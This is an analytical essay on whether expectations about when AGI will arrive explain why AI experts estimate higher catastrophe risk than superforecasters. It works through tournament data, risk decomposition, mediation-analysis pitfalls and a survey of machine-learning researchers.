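# Do AI timelines explain why technical experts give higher estimates of catastrophe?

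## The question and the groups being compared

Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the probability that AI systems will kill much or all of humanity by some date. No such catastrophe has happened, so forecasters rely on argument and judgement instead of past cases. Their estimates differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. People who work on AI or study its dangers often give higher estimates than skilled generalist forecasters do.

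The usual example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median domain expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, nearly eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38% (*The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's forecasts.

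A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy on shorter-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, people qualify either by placing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or by having a very accurate record on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open.

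The two groups may differ so much because they expect powerful AI at different times. This explanation depends on two claims. The first is that working closely with AI systems, or studying them closely, leads people to expect advanced AI sooner. The second is that expecting it sooner leads people to give higher estimates of risk, for two reasons. A question about extinction by 2100 has a deadline, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 sees sixty years in which it might go wrong, while someone who expects it in 2090 sees ten. An early arrival also leaves less time to make the technology safe.

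Experts' own forecasts give the second link some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. But the rapid scenario also includes much more capable AI, able to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. It also covers only experts, so it cannot show by itself why their risk estimates differ from superforecasters'. If both groups expected the same AI in the same year, even a very strong second link could not explain the difference.

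### What the forecasts are about

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. Researchers often reduce it to one number, the year by which the person gives that level a 50% chance of arriving. Timelines are hard to compare across studies because almost every study uses a different level.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive or economic work that people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Field asked about AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists, which is narrower than AGI but in one respect harder to achieve.

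Surveys of researchers usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), set a lower bar for HLMI, requiring only that machines can do the work of most occupations at least as well as an ordinary person. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the older wording to the results of Grace and colleagues.

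Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament set the threshold as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak. The median superforecaster in that survey gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070 but a 13% chance of AGI, which there meant roughly cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. The same people could therefore look more or less sceptical, by a factor of more than three, depending on which figure is quoted.

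Sarma and colleagues explain such differences by separating three stages: a capability first exists, then organisations deploy it, then it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. But differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

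The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some survey respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should fall close together. But the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. If one research team had asked engineers about HLMI and another had asked superforecasters about full automation, they could have found a 69-year gap in timelines even if both groups held the same views.

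Forecasts can also appear to agree when their questions differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's year for AGI is 2050, close to 2047. But this AGI need only outperform strong professionals at most of their non-physical work, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The forecast date is when most members of the panel would agree that it exists. The 2050 date also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the year by which AGI is 50% likely would be later, at the point where the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That point falls between the panel's conditional median of 2050 and its 75% point of 2065. This conversion is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

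The gap between the groups depends heavily on which outcome is being forecast. In most of the forecasting studies, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years. This is a severe test. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Black Death killed perhaps 20% of the world's population, but over decades. In the 2022 tournament, extinction meant either literal extinction or a population below 5,000. For catastrophes from all causes by 2100, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters, a ratio of about two to one. For extinction, the medians are 6% and 1%, a ratio of six to one.

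Existential catastrophe includes extinction as well as outcomes that people survive but from which humanity never recovers. "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's estimate of its probability, generally covers extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Comparing estimates of extinction with estimates of existential catastrophe can make people seem to disagree when they don't. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% with the tournament's extinction figures and finds it sixteen times the superforecasters' number. Ord's estimate runs to 2120, and some of the difference arises because it covers existential catastrophe rather than only extinction.

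Small changes in wording also affect the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second number should have been no larger than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome.

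Several researcher surveys, among them *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) by Zhang and colleagues, told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then asked how likely an "extremely bad" long-run result would be, with human extinction as the example. Because that question assumes HLMI arrives and sets no deadline, a respondent's timeline can affect the answer only indirectly, for instance through the time left to prepare. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, so its answers also depend on whether and when respondents expect HLMI to arrive. The difference between 5% on the first kind of question and 0.38% on the second is therefore very weak evidence about why the respondents disagree.

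### Four kinds of expert

The word "expert" hides as much variety as "AGI". At least four kinds of people answer to it.

Staff at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, see new systems before anyone else and have a professional and financial stake in them. Published machine-learning researchers are a much larger group, mostly academics, and many work on problems that have little to do with the largest models. AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Policy and economics specialists know institutions, labour markets or regulation, and may have little technical experience with AI.

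The main studies drew on these groups in very different proportions:

| Study | Who answered | Kinds of expert |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, highly cited AI authors | Researchers, some theoretical and some technical |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machine-learning researchers, in 2019 | Published researchers |
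| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI publication venues, in 2023 | Published researchers |
| Field | 111 people: 66% academics, 16% industry staff, 9% safety researchers | Mostly academics, with small groups from industry and safety |
| Karger and colleagues | Specialists in AI and other threats to humanity, and superforecasters, in 2022 | Mainly people with publications or work on risk |
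| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at frontier companies, economists, policy experts at non-governmental organisations | Laboratory staff, researchers, and policy and economics specialists |

Pooling these people can reverse a conclusion. Field asked for agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. In this sample, engagement goes with more concern if it is measured by familiarity with safety research, but with less concern if it is measured by having a job in industry. These results are fragile because the sample had no more than about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Müller and Bostrom found a different split, over how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans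 within 30 years of HLMI. Participants in the AGI conferences gave a median of 90%, and the highly cited authors 50%.

The experts behind the tournament's 3% estimate were probably not engineers of frontier systems, so the figure should be read with care. Two analysts classified applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disputes. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that he noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise. He saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so this is weak evidence about the rest. There is firmer evidence about the experts' social ties. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of Effective Altruism, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the tournament report that readers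 quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore reflect membership of a community, or the concerns that lead people to study AI risk, as well as any knowledge of the technology.

### Why the answer matters

If timelines explain the gap, experts and superforecasters should hold similar views of how dangerous AGI would be once it exists, and evidence about the pace of AI should bring their risk estimates together. Superforecasters would raise their estimates if progress were rapid, and experts would lower theirs if it stalled for a long time. Such evidence arrives every month, so the gap would shrink even if the two groups never agreed about AI systems' motives.

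If the gap in estimates remains among people who expect the same AI at the same time, they disagree about what advanced AI would do. The relevant questions are whether it would pursue aims that conflict with human ones, whether people would give it control of critical systems, and whether it could overcome organised resistance or reach the last isolated communities. A new record on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, does little to answer these questions. Forecasters would need evidence on how capable systems behave and how institutions respond to them.

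People close to the tournament have explained its disagreement about AI risk in two ways. The Astral Codex Ten essay says that most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and mainly disagreed about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement about AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. These explanations are closer than they look, because a forecaster can agree with a worried expert that AGI will exist by 2100 but picture a much weaker system.

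The claim can also be tested. In the spring 2026 panel, where both groups answered the same question, the Forecasting Research Institute found a median year for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. If different timelines explained the gap in risk estimates, that gap should be small when the timelines are this close.

Neither result would show whose estimate is right. Two groups might differ only in their timelines and share a badly mistaken view of what AGI would do. Track records offer limited help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 tournament questions that now have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Across four AI benchmarks, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability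 of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. Over all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk.

If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that will be almost no evidence for either group's forecast. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.62% probability of that outcome and the experts' median implies 97%, a ratio of about 1.03.

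## What it means for timelines to explain a gap in risk

Any estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 depends on a timeline, even if the forecaster never states one. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, breaks this century's existential risk from AI into the chance that artificial superintelligence arrives and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The role of timing becomes clearer if the century is split into single years. For each year, take the chance p that AGI first arrives then, and multiply it by the conditional risk r, the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrives in that year. The forecaster's overall risk is the sum of these products:

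risk by 2100 = p(2027) × r(2027) + p(2028) × r(2028) + … + p(2100) × r(2100)

This leaves out catastrophes that weaker AI might cause without AGI, which would need a term of their own.

Expecting AI sooner can raise the sum in three ways. First, it usually means a higher chance that AGI arrives before 2100 (arrival), which increases the total of the p terms. Second, an earlier arrival leaves a longer period at risk before 2100 (exposure). Third, it leaves less time to make the technology safe (preparation). Exposure and preparation make r differ from year to year, so moving probability towards earlier years changes the average risk.

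If two forecasters agree on r for every arrival year, timelines explain the whole gap between their risk estimates. Any gap that remains when both use the same timeline is the residual effect.

### Arrival

Let A be the total chance of AGI by 2100, and let the average conditional risk be the average of r over the possible arrival years, weighted by each year's probability. Overall risk is A times that average. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 75% chance by 2100 and puts the average conditional risk at 4%, for an overall risk of 3%. If the sceptic became certain that AGI would arrive by 2100 but kept the 4% average, the overall risk would rise to 4%. That is 1.33 times the old figure, the largest increase that raising A alone can produce, because A cannot exceed 100%.

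In general, the limit is 1 divided by the sceptic's own A, so it is 2 for someone who gives AGI a 50% chance and 10 for someone who gives it 10%. Doubts about arrival could by themselves produce the tournament's nearly eightfold gap only if the median superforecaster gave AGI about a one in eight chance of arriving by 2100 and the median expert were certain that it would.

The limit on how much timelines can explain also depends on the deadline. A sceptic who gives advanced AI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100 might give it a 20% chance of arriving by 2045. Disagreement about arrival could then explain up to a fivefold gap in estimates of catastrophe by 2045.

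Researchers can remove this route by asking people to assume that AGI arrives by some date, as some of the forecasting studies did. But people can still expect different arrival years before that date. If the date is 2070, one person may picture AGI arriving in 2035 and another in 2065, and their answers will still reflect different amounts of exposure and preparation. Only a question that names a single arrival year removes all three routes.

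### Exposure

How much the extra years matter depends on how the danger is spread over time. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as a large asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single event. McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk because soon after arriving it would either cause a catastrophe or, if it had beneficial goals, be able to prevent later ones. On this view, sixty years of exposure are hardly more dangerous than ten.

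Someone else might think AGI would add a small, steady risk every year. At 0.1% a year, AGI that arrives in 2040 carries a 5.8% risk by 2100, and AGI that arrives in 2090 carries 1.0%. The first risk is nearly six times the second because it builds up over 60 years instead of 10. The ratio shrinks if the annual risk is higher, because a larger share of the total risk then falls in the first decade after AGI arrives. At 5% a year, the risks are 95% and 40%, a ratio of 2.4.

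A survey could remove differences in exposure by asking about catastrophe within, say, twenty years after AGI arrives. Most of the forecasting studies use a calendar deadline instead.

### Preparation

The main argument that early arrival is more dangerous is that it leaves less time for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In McAleese's rough model, superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and each further year of alignment research lowers that by about one percentage point. The risk is then 32% if superintelligence arrives in 2040 and 12% if it arrives in 2060. If two people accepted this model, but one was sure of 2040 and the other of 2060, their risk estimates would differ by a factor of 2.7 even though both were certain that superintelligence was coming. So the 1.33 limit does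 not by itself rule out a large role for timelines.

McAleese calls these numbers very uncertain, and the steady decline is a guess. The early years matter most if researchers solve the easy problems first, but later years matter more if the field keeps growing, or if research becomes more useful once the systems it studies resemble the ones that will eventually be dangerous.

Institutions may also need time. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares a world where AI research is fully automated by 2027 with worlds where this happens later. With about a decade more, governments, companies and individuals would have grown used to AI and would probably be better equipped to handle stronger systems. Progress after automation would probably also be slower than in the 2027 case. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says the whole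 field might have to slow down to study systems that can nearly improve themselves, which also assumes that time is useful.

Some people argue that shorter timelines could be safer. OpenAI's 2023 statement on AGI, reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, reports that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff, meaning gradual progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. One reason was "compute overhang", a stock of computing hardware larger than the first AGI needs, which could let developers scale it up very quickly. If AGI comes early, less of this hardware will have accumulated. Coordination also seemed easier to them under short timelines. McAleese adds that if AGI comes later, cheaper hardware would let more organisations build dangerous systems, including some too poor to pay for safety teams, and a war between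 great powers could wreck cooperation before AGI arrives. But rushing to avoid an overhang leaves less time for alignment research, and McAleese thinks the net effect could easily be harmful.

McAleese also argues that delaying AI could raise total existential risk, because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from engineered pandemics and other new dangers. This argument matters for deciding whether to slow AI down, but it is barely relevant to estimates of catastrophes caused by AI.

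Because of these disagreements, the same change in timelines can raise one person's conditional risk and lower another's. A forecaster who worries mostly about overhang might raise A but lower r after hearing that AGI is coming in 2030.

### Two invented pairs

Suppose Ana works on AI, and Ben and Carl are generalists. Ana and Ben agree about how dangerous AGI would be at any given date. Carl has the same timeline as Ben but thinks AGI would be a tenth as dangerous.

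| AGI arrives | Ana's probability | Ben's and Carl's probability | Conditional risk, Ana and Ben | Conditional risk, Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 60% | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 2051–2075 | 30% | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2076–2100 | 10% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Later or never | 0% | 25% | – | – |

Ana's overall risk is 9.2% (0.6 × 12% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.1 × 2%), which is 2.63 times Ben's 3.5%. Timelines explain the whole gap, because Ben's risk would also be 9.2% if he adopted Ana's dates. Ana is certain that AGI will arrive by 2100 and Ben gives it a 75% chance, which accounts for a factor of 1.33. The remaining factor of 1.97 arises because Ana expects AGI earlier, when it is more dangerous. We cannot tell from the table how much of that factor is due to exposure and how much to preparation.

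Carl's overall risk is 0.35%, and Ana's is about 26 times higher. With Ana's timeline, Carl's risk would rise to only 0.92%. The residual effect is the tenfold difference that would remain between them.

### Ratios, percentage points and the log gap

These factors multiply, which makes it awkward to say what share of a gap each one explains. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The log gap between two forecasters is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their estimates, and it splits into parts:

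log gap in risk = log gap in chance of arrival + log gap in average conditional risk

The log gap between Ana and Carl is ln(26.3), or 3.27. Arrival contributes ln(1.33), or 0.29, and Ana's earlier dates contribute ln(1.97), or 0.68, so timelines account for 30% of the log gap. The residual, their tenfold disagreement about danger, contributes ln(10), or 2.30, which is the other 70%.

A gap can shrink as a ratio while growing in percentage points. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 20% chance by 2100 and a 5% conditional risk, for an overall risk of 1%. A more worried forecaster gives 50% and 12%, for an overall risk of 6%. They differ by a factor of 6, or 5 percentage points. If both assume that AGI arrives, their estimates become 5% and 12%, which differ by a factor of only 2.4 but by 7 points. The ratio fell because the assumption raised the sceptic's estimate fivefold and the other only about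 twofold. The gap in points still grew because both estimates rose, and a given ratio is a larger difference in points when the numbers are larger.

On the log scale, doubts about whether AGI will arrive explained about half of that gap. In percentage points, those doubts had made the gap smaller. The log scale compares ratios, which are the natural choice for explaining a disagreement that arises from multiplying probabilities. The 7-point difference matters more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention if AGI comes.

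The log method cannot handle an estimate of zero, and it counts a difference between 0.001% and 0.01% as much as one between 5% and 50%. The split is also exact only for individuals. Studies usually publish group medians, and the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians, so a split based on medians can leave a remainder that belongs to neither part. For example, if three people give AGI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, with conditional risks of 40%, 2% and 10%, their overall risks are 4%, 1% and 9%. The median overall risk is 4%, but multiplying the median chance of arrival (50%) by the median conditional risk (10%) gives 5%.

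### Mediation analysis

Most surveys record how closely people work with AI, when they expect advanced AI and how dangerous they think it is, but not their estimates of conditional risk year by year. The standard statistical method for such data is mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third, the mediator. Here, timelines are the mediator between technical engagement and risk estimates.

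The traditional version, which Reuben Baron and David Kenny made popular in a 1986 paper, uses three regressions. The first measures how risk estimates differ with engagement, which gives the total effect, c. The second measures how timelines differ with engagement, which gives a. The third predicts risk from engagement and timelines together. It gives b, the effect of timelines among equally engaged people, and c', the direct or residual effect of engagement among people with the same timeline. As Kenny (2025) sets out in an online guide, the total then splits neatly:

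c = c' + ab

Suppose engaged people give risk estimates 4 percentage points higher on average than less engaged people and expect AGI 10 years sooner. Suppose also that, among equally engaged people, expecting AGI one year sooner is associated with a risk estimate 0.3 points higher. The indirect effect, ab, is then 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. The residual is 1 point, so timelines explain 75% of the 4-point gap.

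Kenny warns that this percentage can exceed 100% or be negative, and that it is very unstable when the total effect is small. The total effect could easily be small for AI risk. In Field's survey, industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. If industry staff expect AGI sooner but think it less dangerous at any given date, the two effects could cancel, and a survey would find no total effect even though timelines mattered a great deal.

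The formula also assumes that a year's difference in timelines adds the same amount of risk for everyone, but in the probability model an earlier date adds far more to Ana's estimate than to Carl's. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) defines two effects without this assumption. The *natural indirect effect* is the change in the outcome when only a person's mediator changes, to the value it would have had under the other condition. The *natural direct effect* is the change in the outcome when the condition changes but the mediator keeps its original value.

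In the invented example, Ana represents what Carl would have become if he had worked on AI. Giving Carl Ana's timeline raises his estimate from 0.35% to 0.92%, or 0.57 points, which is 6% of the 8.85-point gap. Giving Ana Carl's timeline lowers her estimate from 9.2% to 3.5%, or 5.7 points, which is 64% of the gap. Both are legitimate indirect effects. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) relays the advice to report both ways of splitting an effect unless the research question favours one.

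The conflict disappears if we measure the effects as ratios. Pearl allows this, and *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) works it out in detail. Giving either person the other's timelines changes their estimate by a factor of 2.63, which is 30% of the gap on a log scale. The two results match exactly only because Carl's conditional risks are a tenth of Ana's at every date. With real forecasters, the two swaps would usually differ somewhat even on a log scale.

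Pearl also defines a *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect that remains when the mediator is fixed at the same value for everybody. Asking all forecasters to assume that AGI arrives in 2040 comes close to this. The answer can depend heavily on the year chosen. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug works only alongside aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug has a direct effect if aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, but not if it is fixed at zero, the patient's untreated level. Similarly, working on AI might make people more worried about AGI in 2030 without changing how they view AGI in 2090.

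### The assumptions

These quantities are all causal, but a survey measures only associations. To interpret the natural effects causally, researchers must assume that no unmeasured factor influences any two of engagement, timelines and risk estimates. They must also assume that engagement does not affect any other factor that influences both timelines and risk estimates.

The assumptions about engagement are doubtful because people choose their careers, and someone who already fears AI may go into AI safety for that reason. The last assumption may also fail, because work on AI may draw people into a community, such as Effective Altruism, that shapes both their timelines and their sense of danger. In that case, the survey cannot isolate the part of the effect that runs through timelines alone. Simply controlling for membership does not solve this, because membership would itself be partly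 a result of engagement.

The analysis also assumes that timelines influence risk estimates and not the reverse. A person alarmed by an argument about misaligned AI might then read forecasts of its arrival and come to expect it sooner. When respondents answer both questions on the same day, researchers cannot tell which belief influenced the other. Schuler and colleagues say this limitation generally applies to data collected at one time.

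*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley) calls the main requirements, taken together, "sequential ignorability". Among people with the same background, engagement must be as good as random, and among those who also have the same engagement, timelines must be as good as random. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to work on AI would guarantee only the first requirement, because it would not assign their timelines. The second cannot be tested with the data. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) concludes that mediation analyses without experiments are likely to be biased, and that experiments remove only some of the problems.

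### Badly measured timelines

Surveys measure timelines poorly. Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and a median year doesn't show how a forecast spreads probability across earlier and later years. Two people can both give 2060 as their median year while one gives AGI a 5% chance by 2035 and the other 25%, and their risk estimates may differ for that reason.

Random error of this kind makes timelines look less important than they are. Noise in the recorded dates makes them predict risk less well than the true timelines would, so the estimate of b is too small. The total effect does not change, so the missing part of the indirect effect is counted in the residual. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) gives a correction for the simplest linear case, which divides the estimated indirect effect by the mediator's reliability, the share of its measured variation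 that is real. Schuler and colleagues give the example that a reliability of 0.80, often considered acceptable, makes the indirect effect about 20% too small.

Suppose engagement raises risk estimates by 4 points, entirely through timelines, and the survey's measure of timelines has a reliability of 0.6 among equally engaged people. The analysis will find an indirect effect of 2.4 points and a residual of 1.6 points, although the true residual is zero. The error is larger if engagement strongly predicts timelines, because equally engaged people then differ less in their actual timelines, and the same amount of noise makes the measure less reliable.

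A larger survey does not help. In *The trouble with triples*, Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023) simulated genetic data with measurement error and tested whether a standard method could recover the true structure. None of the simulated cases involved partial mediation, in which an effect passes partly through the mediator and partly around it. Yet the method selected partial mediation in almost 40% of cases with samples of 200, and in up to 88% with samples of 5,000, because more data strengthened the statistical evidence for a pattern that the error had created. A small but statistically clear gap that remains after controlling for one question about AGI dates therefore does not show that technical people see more danger in the same AI.

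Systematic error can have the opposite effect. If engineers take "AGI" to mean something easier to build than what generalists have in mind, the survey will overstate the difference in their timelines. Timelines could then appear to explain part of the gap in risk estimates that has another cause.

### Hidden common causes

A trait that affects both timelines and risk estimates can bias the result in either direction. Some people may have a general sense that AI is powerful and hard to control, which makes them expect it sooner and fear it more. In the example where each year sooner went with 0.3 points of extra risk, suppose that two thirds of this association came from that general sense. The true b would then be 0.1, so timelines would explain 1 of the 4 points and leave a residual of 3.

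Enthusiasm for technology could have the opposite effect, by making people expect both faster progress and better results. Enthusiasts would then give short timelines and low risk estimates, which would partly hide a real tendency for earlier dates to raise concern. As a result, the survey would understate how much of the gap timelines explain and overstate the residual.

The hidden variable may also be another mediator. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out that an included mediator picks up the effects of omitted mediators that correlate with it. Beliefs about how powerful AI will eventually become are an obvious candidate. Working with AI could lead people to expect more powerful AI, and people who expect that probably also expect AGI sooner. An analysis that measures only timelines would then mistakenly attribute the effect of those beliefs to timelines.

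Researchers often overlook hidden causes. Kenny recalls that the draft of the 1986 paper discussed them, but the journal's editor suggested cutting the passage and the authors agreed. The paper has been cited nearly 125,000 times. Schuler and colleagues summarise reviews which found that fewer than 5% of mediation studies checked how much their results would change if their assumptions were wrong.

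Imai and colleagues offer such a check, which calculates how strongly the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome would have to correlate for the indirect effect to vanish. They applied it to an experiment that assigned 1,801 unemployed people to job-search workshops or a booklet of tips. The workshops seemed to reduce depression slightly by raising people's confidence in their search. A correlation of −0.165 would remove the effect estimated for people in the workshops, and −0.245 the effect estimated for the others. In another study the correlation would have had to reach 0.48, so that result was considerably more robust. Anyone who uses a survey to attribute the gap in AI risk estimates to timelines could also report the correlation that would remove the effect. Readers could then judge whether general alarm about AI, or membership of a worried community, might plausibly produce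 a correlation that large.

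## Surveys of researchers: does technical engagement go with shorter timelines or higher risk?

If timelines explain why people closer to AI worry more, those people should give earlier dates for AGI and higher estimates of risk. A survey can test this if it records how respondents work with AI and asks them about both timelines and risk. Few surveys do all of this. Those that come near it measure closeness to AI by job, knowledge of technical terms, citations and years in the field, or how much thought respondents have given to the subject, and the answer depends heavily on the measure used.

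### Safety researchers, academics and industry staff

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents all had graduate training in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience. Field took nine statements from the commonest objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Nobody gave a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe. These are the average ratings for six of the statements:

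| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
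| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were the least likely to think AGI was too far off to worry about and the least likely to call the risks overstated, as the timelines explanation predicts. But industry staff were more dismissive of the risk than academics even though they expected AGI slightly sooner, which doesn't fit that explanation.

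The difference between industry and academia could easily be chance, though. The averages in the table fit group sizes of only 7 safety researchers, out of ten or so in the sample, 14 industry staff and 55 academics, presumably because some people stopped before giving their occupation. Chance alone would typically separate groups of 14 and 55 by almost 0.4 points on these statements, and industry and academia differ by only 0.25 points on the distance of AGI and 0.30 on whether the risks are overstated. But even with only seven safety researchers, their 1.70-point gap from academics on the second statement is about three and a half times what chance would typically produce.

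Agreement with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" is also a poor measure of a person's timeline. Of two people who expect AGI in 2060, one might agree because 2060 seems remote, and the other might disagree because making AGI safe could take that long. Someone who thinks AGI will be harmless has no reason to worry about it, however soon they expect it. Because the statement partly measures the attitude to risk that timelines are supposed to explain, responses to it would correlate with responses to other statements about risk even if timelines had no effect on concern.

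The statement about existing methods has less of this problem, since people who think current methods are enough probably expect AGI sooner. Safety researchers again differed from the other groups, but industry staff agreed with the statement slightly less than academics did, so by this measure industry staff would not have shorter timelines than academics.

Field also reports a strong correlation between "timelines" and views of risk, but "timelines" here means when respondents want AGI, not when they expect it. Respondents chose between never building AGI, building it eventually but not soon, building it soon, and developing more powerful systems as fast as possible. Those who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly (3.4 on average), and those who would never build it disagreed (1.8). People who think a technology is dangerous naturally want it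 later, regardless of when they expect it to arrive.

These answers suggest that shorter timelines could explain a good part of the safety researchers' extra concern, but probably not all of it. Safety researchers differ from academics by 1.32 points on how distant AGI is and by 1.70 points on whether the risks are overstated. If answers to the two statements were perfectly correlated among people with the same kind of job, the difference on timelines would account for about 1.2 of the 1.70 points, or 70%. The figure is 1.2 rather than 1.32 because answers about risk are slightly less spread out. With a more realistic correlation of 0.5, the share would be 35%. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on seven people, and a one-line question about AGI's distance is a noisy measure, which lowers the share.

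### Knowing machine learning and knowing the arguments about risk

Job titles indicate only roughly what people know. Field also asked respondents to rate how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Concept | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which computers learn from data | 0% |
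| Logistic regression | A simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Models of many variables in which each depends directly on its neighbours | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Checking and controlling systems more capable than their overseers | 58% |
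| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same intermediate aims | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

So most of these machine-learning specialists knew little or nothing about three of the four safety concepts. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about the harder machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. Across all respondents, the most concerned were slightly less familiar with machine learning.

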